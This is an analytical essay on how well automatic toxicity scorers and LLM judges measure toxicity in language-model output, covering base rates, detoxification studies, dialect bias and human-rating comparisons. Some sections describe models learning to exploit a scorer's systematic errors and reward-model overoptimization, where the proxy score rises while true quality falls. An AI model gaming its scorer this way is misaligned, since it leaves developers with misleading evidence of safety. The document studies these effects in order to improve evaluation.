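### What a score of 0.7 means when toxicity is rare

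The meaning of each individual score changes with prevalence too, as the earlier example of a score of 0.8 showed. For any score calibrated on a half-toxic test set, the general rule is as follows, provided that toxic and harmless texts each get the same range of scores in the new collection as before:

odds that a text is toxic = score / (1 − score) × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

If 5% of texts are toxic, a score of 0.7 gives odds of 7/3 × 1/19, or about 0.12, that a text is toxic. The probability is therefore 11%, not 70%. If only 1% of texts are toxic, the probability drops to about 2%, and a text would need a score of 0.99 to have an even chance of being toxic.

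Researchers have read Perspective's scores on machine-written text as probabilities. Gehman and colleagues wrote that Jigsaw's calibration allowed them to do so. But toxic text is much rarer in the output of a less toxic language model than in a test set where half the examples are toxic.

The formula assumes that detoxification changes the number of toxic texts but not what they are like. A developer may, however, remove open insults first and leave veiled ones, which score lower. A high score would then be even less likely to be right than the formula implies. If the developer removes friendly swearing along with the insults, fewer harmless texts will get high scores, which can make a high score more reliable than the formula implies. Only human labels on the new output can show which has happened.

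### The worst of 25 continuations

Most research on detoxification uses two measures from Gehman and colleagues' *RealToxicityPrompts*. Both are based on Perspective's scores for 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged across prompts. This is the measure that fell for UDDIA on rescoring. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

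GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity score was 0.51 after harmless prompts and 0.75 after toxic ones. Its probability of toxicity rose from 48% to 88%. GPT-3, a far larger model, had almost identical results.

Looking at the worst continuation makes sense for a developer, because a chatbot that insults one customer in 25 is a problem even if its average reply is polite. But the highest score may also be the scorer's worst mistake. If the scorer wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 25 harmless continuations is:

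1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40

A language model that never wrote anything toxic would therefore have a "probability of toxicity" of 40%. With the scorer from the table above, a model with a prevalence of 10% would get 92%, one with 1% would get 51%, and one with 0.1% would get 41%. The measure clearly separates a prevalence of 10% from one of 1%, but below 1% it mostly measures false alarms.

The 40% figure assumes independent errors, which is an extreme case. Continuations of the same prompt share a topic, so a prompt about gay rights might set off false alarms in many of them at once. If the scorer were always right or wrong about all 25 continuations of a prompt together, harmless text would get only 2%. Real results for such a scorer should lie between 2% and 40%, depending on the prompts.

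The maximum also depends on how many texts the model writes. With no prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. The same name can also refer to different measures. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxicity probability as an average score expressed as a percentage, rather than the chance of at least one high score in 25 texts.

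Current models rarely produce toxic text, which leaves these measures with very few toxic examples. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran 1,000 of the prompts through two language models 100 times each, and describes the vast majority of prompts as unlikely to produce a toxic response. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) used Detoxify to score one continuation per prompt from four small and medium-sized chat models. In a trial with 2,000 prompts, the average score for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B was 0.003, and the highest-scoring tenth of its continuations averaged only 0.02.

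When so few texts score high, comparisons between models depend on a handful of them. In that trial, adding random noise to the model's input seemed to make the extreme scores much more extreme, but the difference shrank about thirtyfold when Zhou used 30,000 prompts. High scores also cluster just below 1. For another model, Mistral-Nemo, 14% of the top 1% of scores were above 0.9, so an average of maximum scores is little help in judging which of two clearly toxic texts is worse. Zhou collected no human labels, so it is unclear how many of the high scores were right.

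### DeepMind's test of detoxified models

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) collected human labels while making a language model progressively less toxic. They started with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, small by today's standards, which they had trained to continue web text but not to act as a chatbot. They tried three methods of detoxification.

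The first was to filter the training data, using Perspective to remove every document that scored above a limit, and train a new model on the rest. The strictest limit, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. The second was to filter the output. The model wrote up to four continuations and stopped at the first that a separate toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none scored that low, the system returned the lowest-scoring one. The third, PPLM, used another small classifier to steer the model's internal calculations away from toxic wording as it wrote.

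The table shows how each method affected the probability of toxicity. Its last column gives the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings of the same model's texts.

| Method | After harmless prompts | After toxic prompts | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Training filter (0.05) | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
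| Training and output filters | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

Welbl and colleagues took 300 texts from each setting and had at least three of 49 human raters judge each one. The raters saw the prompt but judged only what the continuation added, choosing from Perspective's four answers. The researchers dropped the rare "not sure" answers and averaged the rest, counting both "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the unmodified model, so the raters often disagreed with each other.

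Average toxicity scores from people and from Perspective generally fell together across the methods. This supports using Perspective scores to check whether a strong intervention has worked.

High scores on individual texts, however, became much less reliable. As detoxification got stronger, people judged a shrinking share of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic, until most were false positives. According to Welbl and colleagues' summary for DeepMind's website, the average human rating of these texts fell to near zero while Perspective's average stayed around 0.85. One passage from a heavily filtered model, about learning the double bass and the bassoon in ten weeks, scored 0.95, and a description of a Belgian-style ale scored 0.90.

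The two findings are compatible. When prevalence in the imaginary models fell from 10% to 1%, the number of flags correctly fell too, from 980 to 278, but precision fell from 82% to 29%. Averages can keep tracking human judgement long after most individual flags have become wrong. They stop being useful when nearly all the remaining flags are false alarms, and Welbl and colleagues suspected that the field had reached an "exhaustion point" for automatic measures.

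Rarity is probably not the whole explanation. The correlation was as high with all three methods combined as with none, whereas rarity alone should have made it lowest with all three. However, the combined version produced so few high-scoring texts that this result is weak evidence about high scores. The researchers also compared the human ratings with the scores of the classifier from their output filter. Under the strictest training filter, its correlation with the raters fell only from 0.59 to 0.54, while Perspective's fell from 0.49 to 0.30. Both classifiers scored the same texts, so prevalence was the same for both. Something else must have lowered Perspective's correlation more, perhaps the use of its scores to choose the training data.

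### The effect of oversampling high scores

High-scoring texts were too rare for Welbl and colleagues to find enough by random sampling, so they generated up to 100 continuations per prompt and sorted them into four bands by score. They drew 35% of the sample from each of the two lower bands and 15% from each of the two upper bands, so a sample of 300 would include 45 texts scoring 0.75 or more. They took fewer texts from the upper bands partly to limit how much abuse the raters had to read.

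Choosing texts by score doesn't change the share of texts at a given score that are toxic. The finding about false positives therefore largely stands, although the bands used the score of prompt and continuation together, while the finding concerns the continuation alone. A bigger weakness is that with all three methods combined, only three texts were left in the top band, far too few to estimate precision.

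Oversampling distorts averages, so the researchers weighted each rating by how common its band was in the model's real output. This removes the distortion but leaves the averages dependent on very few texts. If 99% of a model's output falls in the lowest band, the 105 rated texts from that band represent almost all of it. If every rater called just one of those texts toxic, the model's average would rise by nearly one percentage point, which could be as much as the true rate of toxic output. The human averages are good enough to show that strong detoxification worked, but too noisy to rank the least toxic versions.

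### Identity terms, dialect and the price of lower scores

Many of the remaining high scores came from the learned shortcut of treating identity terms as signs of toxicity. After the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the model's outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the unmodified model. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

If abusive texts disappear and harmless mentions of "gay" continue at the same rate, those mentions will make up a growing share of the high scores. These figures therefore don't mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people seven times as often. But some of the texts were toxic. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 of the continuations and judged 32% to be false positives and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear.

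A developer who keeps pushing the score down at this stage may mainly be teaching the model to avoid certain subjects. Welbl and colleagues warn that further reductions might not make the output any less toxic to human readers. Filtering their training data had already made the model worse at predicting real text. The strictest filter raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, to about that of an unfiltered model a third of the size. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%.

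Filtering should increase a model's loss most on toxic text, and it did, by 34% on the documents that Perspective rated most toxic and 7% on those it rated least toxic. But it also increased the loss more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, and more for Wikipedia sentences about actresses than for sentences about male actors. The unfiltered model had predicted the sentences about men and women equally well. Raters who read the output could not see what the model had become worse at writing about, and they found 97% of its texts comprehensible, compared with 98% before filtering.

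Welbl and colleagues also tested dialect by giving the models tweets to continue. After detoxification, the probability of toxicity according to Perspective was 0.22 for prompts in African American English and 0.14 for prompts in white-aligned English. The average human ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, so they did not show the same gap. The researchers take this as evidence of the limits of automatic measures.

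The evidence is weaker than it looks because the standard errors of the human ratings, 0.03 and 0.04, were as large as the ratings. The two measures also aren't directly comparable, because 0.22 is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores high, while 0.02 is an average for single texts. If the 25 continuations were independent, 0.22 and 0.14 would mean that about 1.0% and 0.6% of single continuations were flagged. A hundred rated texts per dialect are too few to detect a difference of 0.4 percentage points.

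### Chat models in 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies have repeated this kind of test on chat models, and most report only overall agreement. However, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) published enough detail to calculate precision. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, they changed a small part of a chat model's parameters so that it would stop answering harmful requests. They tested it on 100 manipulative prompts before and after editing and had another language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, label each reply as safe or unsafe. Two people then labelled the replies of one chat model, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B.

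Before editing, Gemini flagged 84 of the English replies and the people flagged 88, with 96% agreement. The four disagreements equal the difference between the two counts, so each was an unsafe reply that Gemini had missed, and all 84 of its flags were right. After editing with the more effective of two methods, Gemini flagged seven and the people flagged three, again with 96% agreement. This time all four disagreements were false alarms, so only three of Gemini's seven flags were right. The same reasoning works for most of the other settings.

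| Setting | Unsafe according to people | Flagged by Gemini | Correct flags | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, before editing | 88 | 84 | 84 (100%) | 96% |
| Chinese, weaker method | 82 | 82 | 80 (98%) | 96% |
| English, weaker method | 29 | 31 | 29 (94%) | 98% |
| Chinese, stronger method | 3 | 5 | 3 (60%) | 98% |
| English, stronger method | 3 | 7 | 3 (43%) | 96% |
| Chinese, stronger method applied in English | 2 | 3 | 1 (33%) | 97% |

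As unsafe replies become rare, Gemini's precision falls from nearly perfect to less than half, while agreement hardly changes. For the English replies, kappa drops from 0.83 to 0.58 with the stronger method. Each of the last three rows has only a few flags, but together only seven of their 15 flags are correct. This could happen even if Gemini had not become any worse. Four false alarms among 97 safe replies is a false-positive rate of 4%, which would produce about half a false alarm on average among the 12 safe replies before editing.

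Dong and colleagues conclude from the high agreement that their evaluation is reliable. It is reliable enough to show that editing removed most unsafe replies, which people confirmed, but not to compare two edited models when one has three flags and the other seven. The labels also cover safety rather than toxicity, and polite instructions for hacking a cash machine are unsafe without being rude.

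Their study describes another problem that better agreement would not reveal. Some edited models stopped giving harmful answers because they had stopped making sense, and replied with strings such as "Car. Car. Car." A scorer will rate such text harmless, and so will a person asked only about harm. The strongest setting in *CausalDetox* (2026), which steers selected parts of a model as it writes, seems to have a similar problem. It cut the average Detoxify score on one dataset to 0.011, but fluency, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.47 for the unmodified model to 0.45.

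*CausalDetox* used a gentler setting and found, as Welbl and colleagues had, that average human ratings and average automatic scores fell together. Two annotators, who did not know which method had produced each text, rated outputs from Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. Their average rating fell by 23%, from 0.240 to 0.184, and the average Detoxify score across the same three datasets fell by about 26%. With 60 outputs per method, the drop in human ratings amounts to only three or four texts and could be due to chance. Nearly a fifth of the outputs were still toxic after detoxification, so the study didn't test what happens when toxicity is rare. The paper also doesn't report separately on the texts with high scores.

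Overall agreement is even less informative when a study doesn't report how many of its items were toxic. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), which tests chat models in languages spoken in Singapore, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched human judgement on 93.25% of 400 sampled items. If fewer than 27 of those items were hateful, a judge that never flagged anything would have done at least as well. The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini was 93% to 99% accurate on existing hate speech detection tests, but those tests contain far more hate than a well-behaved chatbot's replies.

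Some evaluations deliberately raise the prevalence of toxic text. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gives models toxic prompts under three different instructions, including one that orders them to write toxic text and one that forbids it. It counts Perspective scores of 0.5 or more as toxic under all three. A flag is more likely to be right when the model has been told to write toxic text, so the comparison will tend to understate how much the instructions matter. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) used Perspective to score models' replies to attempts to get around their safeguards, and found no substantial difference between open and proprietary models. The models may be equally toxic, or the high scores may be largely false alarms that all the models share.

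The same uncertainty affects toxicity rates measured in everyday use. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots. Detoxify flagged 1.6% of the chatbots' messages and OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 3.2%. A false-positive rate of 2% would be enough to account for all of Detoxify's flags even if none of the messages were toxic.

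The two scorers also give different results for which chatbot is most toxic. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of messages from Anthropic's Claude and 3.7% from xAI's Grok, while OpenAI's service flagged 3.1% of Claude's and 6.3% of Grok's. The Claude figures come from only 946 conversations, and Yan and colleagues used a low Detoxify threshold of 0.1, which makes false alarms more likely. They did not have people check the flags, so neither ranking has been tested against human judgement. Reading a few hundred flagged messages from each chatbot would show how many flags were right.

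## Using one scorer to filter, train and grade language models

When toxicity is rare, a scorer's flags are less reliable, even if a developer uses the scores only to count toxic texts. Many developers also use the scores to choose training data, reward a model during training or pick the best of several replies. This adds a second problem, because selecting for low scores favours texts whose toxicity the scorer has underestimated as well as harmless ones.

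### How much of a lower score people would notice

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that every text's score has two parts:

score = human judgement + error

Both parts follow normal distributions, and the error is independent of the judgement. (Scores in this model can take any value, not just 0 to 1.) If a developer selects texts with low scores, people will on average notice only part of the improvement:

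share = var(judgement) / (var(judgement) + var(error))

If the error variance is 1, judgement variance makes up 80% of the total when it is 4, and 20% when it is 0.25. The judgement variance is large if a language model writes both abuse and pleasantries, and small if nearly all its texts are about equally harmless. Detoxifying a model therefore lowers this share even if the scorer's errors stay the same size.

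The table describes a system that writes four replies and keeps the one with the lowest score. On average, that score will be 1.03 standard deviations below the mean.

| Judgement variance | Fall in score | Fall in toxicity as people judge it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.30 | 1.84 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.23 | 20% |

For the less toxic model, the score falls half as far as for the more toxic one, but people see only an eighth as much improvement. The rest of the drop in score comes from picking replies that the scorer happened to underrate. The percentages are only illustrative, because real toxicity is not normally distributed. Most texts are harmless and a few are very toxic.

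In this model, choosing low scores always helps at least a little. That can change if errors are systematic, meaning that they follow features of the text, as Perspective's do with identity terms, dialect and veiled hostility. A language model can learn to exploit a systematic error because it recurs. If a tenth of a model's texts mention gay people and the scorer adds 0.3 to each of them, the model can lower its average score by 0.03 by avoiding the subject, without its texts becoming any less toxic.

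Systematic errors can even make the output worse. If judgement and error are correlated, the formula needs their covariance:

share = (var(judgement) + cov) / (var(judgement) + var(error) + 2 cov)

The covariance is negative if the scorer underrates the most toxic texts, which could happen once the open insults are gone and most of the remaining hostility is veiled. With variances of 0.25 and 1 and a covariance of −0.3, the share is about −8%, so people would judge the texts about 0.08 points more toxic for each point the score fell.

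Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a reversal of this kind in reward models rather than toxicity scorers. Reward models predict which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use them to train chatbots. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of *n* answers.

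The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score, which counted as the true reward, rose at first and then fell. When the system picked the best of *n* answers, the true reward followed this curve:

true reward = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the output from where it started, while α and β depend on the scorer. The reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the stretch beyond the peak "overoptimization", where the true reward falls as the score rises. Independent normal errors cannot produce this fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the real errors had some other form or that something else was also going wrong.

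They also found that larger reward models and more training data led to higher true rewards. A better scorer can therefore be a safer target, which gives some support to the assumption that better models bring scores closer to human judgement. But we cannot tell from these results how far a developer could optimise against Perspective before people saw the output getting worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same general pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4 as the judge.

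### From the training filter to the grade

Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which Perspective affects a language model at three stages. Developers first use it to remove documents from the training data, as Google and DeepMind have reported doing. They then use its scores to label examples for detoxification methods, and finally to grade the results.

An invented set of 1,000 training documents shows what can go wrong.

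| Type of document | Number | People's label | Scorer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open abuse | 100 | Toxic | Toxic |
| Veiled hostility | 50 | Toxic | Not toxic |
| Harmless, mentions a minority | 50 | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Other harmless text | 800 | Not toxic | Not toxic |

People judge 150 of the 1,000 documents toxic, and the scorer also flags 150, but only 100 documents are in both groups. A filter removes the 150 that the scorer flags. If a language model then reproduces the mix of the remaining 850, 5.9% of its output will be veiled hostility and none of it will mention the minority. Toxicity would fall from 15% to 5.9% by human judgement, and from 15% to zero by the scorer.

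The grade cannot reveal either error. The scorer passes veiled hostility in the output for the same reason it did in the training data. It also cannot detect that harmless text about the minority is missing, because it grades only what the model writes. Human raters would notice the hostility, but they would also overlook the missing subject unless somebody tested how well the model could write about it. Real filters are less thorough than this one, and the strictly filtered model that Welbl and colleagues tested still wrote about gay people.

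Hartmann and colleagues cite *DExperts* as a method that used Perspective's scores as training labels, but that is not quite right. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used comments that people had labelled for a Jigsaw competition. They trained one copy of GPT-2, the "expert", on about 1.4 million comments that no rater had called toxic. Another copy, the "anti-expert", learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half the raters had called toxic. As the main model writes, the method adjusts its preference for each possible next token:

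new preference = main model + 2 × (expert − anti-expert)

If the anti-expert likes an insult much more than the expert does, the insult becomes less likely.

Liu and colleagues used Perspective only to grade the output. Training and grading therefore shared Jigsaw's way of labelling comments, but not the errors that Perspective's own model adds. DAPT, one of the methods they compared with theirs, relied on Perspective for both training and grading. It continues a model's training on harmless text, in this case the 2% of a large collection of web pages that Perspective scored as least toxic.

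According to Perspective, the probability of toxicity after harmless prompts was 0.520 for GPT-2, 0.360 with DAPT and 0.128 with DExperts. Liu and colleagues, aware of Perspective's biases, also asked people to compare pairs of texts. Raters chose DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than they chose GPT-2. This confirms the direction of the change but not its size, because Perspective's figure is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations scores high, while the raters saw one continuation from each model.

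### What detoxification does to minority dialects

If a scorer overrates the toxicity of a dialect, a platform may remove harmless comments, and a language model trained on the same error may become worse at using the dialect. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested this with four ways of detoxifying GPT-2. Two were DAPT and PPLM, the steering method that Welbl and colleagues also used. The third, GeDi, combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model, and the fourth kept the least toxic of ten continuations. All four learned from human-labelled Jigsaw comments, so the study tests the effect of errors in those labels rather than in Perspective's scores.

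Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. A higher value means the model predicts the text less well. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 for harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English, and that ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers made GeDi stronger.

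Perplexity can exaggerate the practical harm, because it heavily penalises a model that almost rules out a few common dialect words, even if the model's other predictions are good. Crowd workers therefore compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with GPT-2's. They judged the detoxified text less toxic but usually worse written, and the drop in quality was larger after prompts in African American English. They preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic only half as often after those prompts as after white-aligned ones.

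Some of the damage came from training on comments and testing on tweets, but that mismatch also affects white-aligned tweets. Xu and colleagues blame the difference on the labels, which link both the dialect and identity terms with toxicity. Steering a model away from examples labelled toxic therefore also steers it away from the dialect and the terms. The researchers cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

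The study may understate the problem, because Xu and colleagues used Perspective to decide which test tweets were harmless. This would have excluded any harmless tweets in dialect that Perspective wrongly flagged, and a detoxified model is likely to do worst on those tweets.

### Human ratings of models trained on the score

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that optimising against Perspective can work. The researchers used Perspective's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. GPT-2 wrote continuations, Perspective scored them, and the researchers sorted them into five groups from most to least toxic. They trained the model to associate each group with a special marker, had it write new text with the marker for the least toxic group, and repeated the process. They also penalised the model for moving too far from the original GPT-2.

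The probability of toxicity after harmless prompts, as scored by Perspective, fell from 0.520 for GPT-2 to 0.035 for Quark, a detoxified version of GPT-2. Human raters compared Quark's texts with those of the original model and five other detoxified versions. In most comparisons, they judged neither text less toxic than the other.

| Compared with | Its probability of toxicity (Perspective) | Raters found Quark less toxic | Raters found the other less toxic |
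|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 21% | 7% |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 20% | 8% |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 12% | 12% |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 15% | 6% |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 14% | 10% |
| PPO | 0.044 | 12% | 12% |

PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that also used Perspective as its reward. Leaving DAPT aside, Quark's leads over the other models follow the same order in the human ratings as in Perspective's scores. This agreement and people's clear preference for Quark over the original model give the scores considerable support.

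DAPT is an exception. If the 25 continuations of each prompt were independent, Perspective would have flagged about 1.8% of DAPT's texts and 0.14% of Quark's, yet the raters saw no difference. This would be expected if Quark had learned to lower its Perspective scores in ways that people don't notice, but there are other possible explanations. Lu and colleagues took the older methods' scores from the *DExperts* paper, so Perspective may have changed before it scored Quark. Both models also produced toxic text so rarely that a modest number of comparisons could miss a real difference. With a second set of prompts, for writing stories, raters did find a difference, judging Quark less toxic in 16% of comparisons and DAPT less toxic in 10%.

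Perspective's score can improve while the writing gets worse, as happened with a more aggressive version of Quark. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the least toxic fifth of the texts, the probability of toxicity on their validation prompts fell from 0.035 to 0.014. But the diversity of the model's word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43, so it repeated itself much more, which Perspective does not measure. Lu and colleagues also warn that their models inherit Perspective's biases, which comparing toxicity after ordinary prompts would not necessarily reveal.

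Scores and human ratings can also improve together when the score is not the reward. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, trained versions of GPT-3 on 80 answers that a professional writer wrote to follow a set of stated values, such as that beauty is subjective. Perspective then gave the models' replies lower scores, and human raters who did not know which model had written each reply gave them better marks for fitting the stated values, which is different from judging how toxic they were. Perspective also influenced the training indirectly, because the researchers used its scores, together with human ratings, to find weaknesses in an earlier version and add examples. But the models never received a score as a reward, so they had less opportunity than Quark to exploit Perspective's errors.

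### When a second scorer is good evidence

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often check a result with another scorer. This works well if the second scorer makes different mistakes. In the simple model above, a second scorer with independent errors would on average measure exactly the improvement that people see, because it is no more likely to underrate the texts that the first scorer underrated than any others.

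A test on AI-generated images shows how such a check can work. In *TIDIER*, Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026) compared an unmodified image generator with four ways of reducing hateful stereotypes in its pictures, including two versions of their own method. Their main scorer shared no components with that method. They rescored the same images with three other systems, whose rankings of the five conditions correlated with the main scorer's ranking at 0.90, 0.975 and 0.90.

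With only five conditions, a correlation of 0.90 means that two neighbours have swapped places. A random ranking would do at least that well about 4% of the time. All three systems ranked the best version of TIDIER first, and its toxicity reduction was 59% on each, compared with 64% on the main scorer, so the improvement is unlikely to be specific to one scorer. The scorers ranked two older methods differently where the main scorer's results were close, at 0.17 and 0.21, so the check is less useful for small differences. The study's human annotators checked the database behind the method but did not rate the images, so an error common to all four scorers could have gone unnoticed.

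Detoxify is the most convenient second scorer for toxic text, but a poor choice. Its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Perspective's on American political tweets, as mentioned earlier, but both scorers were trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. Detoxify's documentation warns that it will rate swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", which is also a well-known fault of Perspective. The two can also give different scores despite a high correlation. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, the average tweet scored 0.19 on Perspective and 0.11 on Detoxify.

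Splitting the error into a part that both scorers share and a part that is unique to each shows why 0.85 proves so little. If both scorers' scores vary by the same amount, their correlation is:

correlation = (var(judgement) + var(shared error)) / var(score)

Suppose two scorers have a correlation of 0.85 with each other. If they share no errors, human judgement accounts for 85% of the variance in their scores, and each scorer has a correlation of 0.92 with human judgement (the square root of 0.85). But if human judgement accounts for only 25% of the variance and shared error for another 60%, each scorer's correlation with human judgement is only 0.5.

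In the second case, a developer who optimised against Perspective and checked the result with Detoxify would be badly misled, because Detoxify's scores would reflect 85% of the improvement in Perspective's score, while people would notice only 25%. OpenAI's Moderation API has a lower correlation with Perspective, 0.72, but it might still be the better check if it shares fewer of Perspective's errors. The correlation alone doesn't show whether it does, because a scorer may disagree with Perspective either by avoiding its mistakes or by making more of its own. Finding out requires human ratings of some of the same texts.

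## Whether large language models judge toxicity more as people do

Some researchers have replaced Perspective with an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate text in place of a human rater. The switch allows a direct test of whether scores approach human judgement as scorers improve.

Perspective learned to recognise toxicity from millions of labelled comments. An LLM judge needs no training on toxicity labels, because it gets written instructions much as a human rater would. In a minimal prompt, the researcher asks for a rating from 1 to 7, explains the ends of the scale and specifies the answer format. A program then extracts the number from the model's answer. A longer prompt may describe every point on the scale, set out rules for hard cases and include a few example sentences with their correct ratings. To measure incivility instead of toxicity, a researcher can rewrite the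 prompt without collecting a new training set. But because prompts vary, two studies that used the same model may have asked it different questions.

An LLM judge can also rate how toxic a text is, whereas Perspective estimates how many readers would object. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of the American immigration debate on X, gives this as its main reason for avoiding Perspective. In that study, ratings from an OpenAI model correlated with human ratings at 0.77, and those from Google's small Gemma model at 0.72. Perspective's correlation with Gehman and colleagues' ratings of 100 web documents was higher, at 0.83, but the texts and raters were different, and showing which scorer is better would require testing them on the same texts.

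### Ten models against Perspective and Detoxify

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, made such a comparison on 521 short English sentences. Fifteen people recruited online rated each sentence from 1 ("not at all toxic") to 7 ("very toxic"), and the researchers treated the average rating as the correct answer. Agreement among the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68.

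The researchers tested ten recent language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. They tested each model with three prompts, from a one-line instruction to a detailed guide, and four rating scales, which made 120 different judges. They converted all the ratings, and the scores from Perspective and Detoxify, to the 1–7 scale.

| Scorer | Average bias, ignoring its sign | Average error per sentence |
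|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Perspective | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Detoxify | 1.03 | 1.31 |

Error per sentence is a better guide than bias to how closely a scorer follows people. Bias is the difference between the scorer's average rating and the human average, so ratings that are too high can cancel out ratings that are too low. The judges' error per sentence was about a third smaller than Perspective's. Both classifiers rated sentences too low on average.

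More detailed prompts raised the judges' alpha against the human averages, from 0.910 with the one-line prompt to 0.916 with a short guide and 0.941 with the long one. These figures aren't comparable with the raters' 0.68, which measures agreement between individuals. The judges were compared with an average of 15 people, which is much less noisy than one person's rating.

A fairer comparison is with the average of a small group of new raters. An alpha of 0.68 means that about 68% of the variance in individual ratings comes from differences between sentences and 32% from disagreement. Averaging *n* raters divides the disagreement by *n*. If raters' deviations are independent and the points on the scale are evenly spaced, the alpha between *n* new raters' average and the original 15 raters' average is:

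alpha = 1 − (0.32/*n* + 0.32/15) / (1.36 + 0.32/*n* + 0.32/15)

This gives 0.80 for one rater, 0.91 for three and 0.94 for five. A judge with the shortest prompt therefore did about as well as three raters together, and one with the longest prompt about as well as five. Similarly, Amin and colleagues' models estimated women's opinion as well as the labels of three to five women did.

Wulczyn and colleagues' 2016 Wikipedia classifier could also replace three to five workers, so the newer models don't obviously replace more people. Their advantage is that they worked from a one-line prompt with no rated examples, whereas the classifier had learned from a large set of labels by the same pool of workers.

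### What the comparison leaves open

The classifiers' errors are hard to interpret because their scores are probabilities, not ratings of severity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff stretched them to fit:

converted rating = 1 + 6 × score

Perspective could perfectly predict the share of raters who would call a text toxic and still do badly on this comparison. If every rater gives a dismissive remark a 2, for "slightly toxic", and 5% would call it toxic in a yes-or-no question, a perfect prediction of 0.05 converts to a rating of 1.3, an error of 0.7. If everyone agrees that another sentence is toxic but rates it only 5, a perfect prediction of 1 converts to 7, an error of 2.

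Perspective's average error was 0.97 and its bias was 0.82, so ratings that were too low must account for about 92% of its total error. A researcher could probably remove part of that error by fitting a curve from Perspective's scores to a few dozen human ratings. The judges' longer prompts included rated examples, which gave them similar help. But examples can't explain the whole gap between Perspective and the judges, because the judges' average bias was only 0.21 even with the one-line prompt.

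Stretching the scores doesn't change their order, so comparing how well each scorer ranks the sentences would avoid the problem. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report neither a rank correlation nor an alpha for the two classifiers. Their appendix lists a "rank-biserial correlation" of 0.74 for Perspective and 0.63 for Detoxify, but this measures how one-sided the errors are, from 0 if high and low ratings balance to 1 if all the errors go the same way. Perspective may therefore rank the sentences almost as well as the judges do, or much worse. The sentences are public, so anyone who still has access to Perspective could check before it closes.

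The choice of sentences probably favoured the judges too. xAI's language model Grok 4.1 wrote them at several levels of toxicity, and the researchers then left out the most toxic level to protect the raters. Grok's instructions illustrated that level with swearing and open hatred, which Perspective usually scores high, so including it would probably have reduced Perspective's bias.

The remaining sentences make sense on their own and leave little doubt about what the writer meant. They include no friendly insults, replies whose meaning depends on an earlier message, or slurs that members of a group use among themselves, all of which cause many of Perspective's errors. They also cover the range from harmless to hateful fairly evenly. Alpha would be lower on an ordinary comment section, where nearly everything is harmless and the differences between comments are small.

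### How the design of a judge moves its ratings

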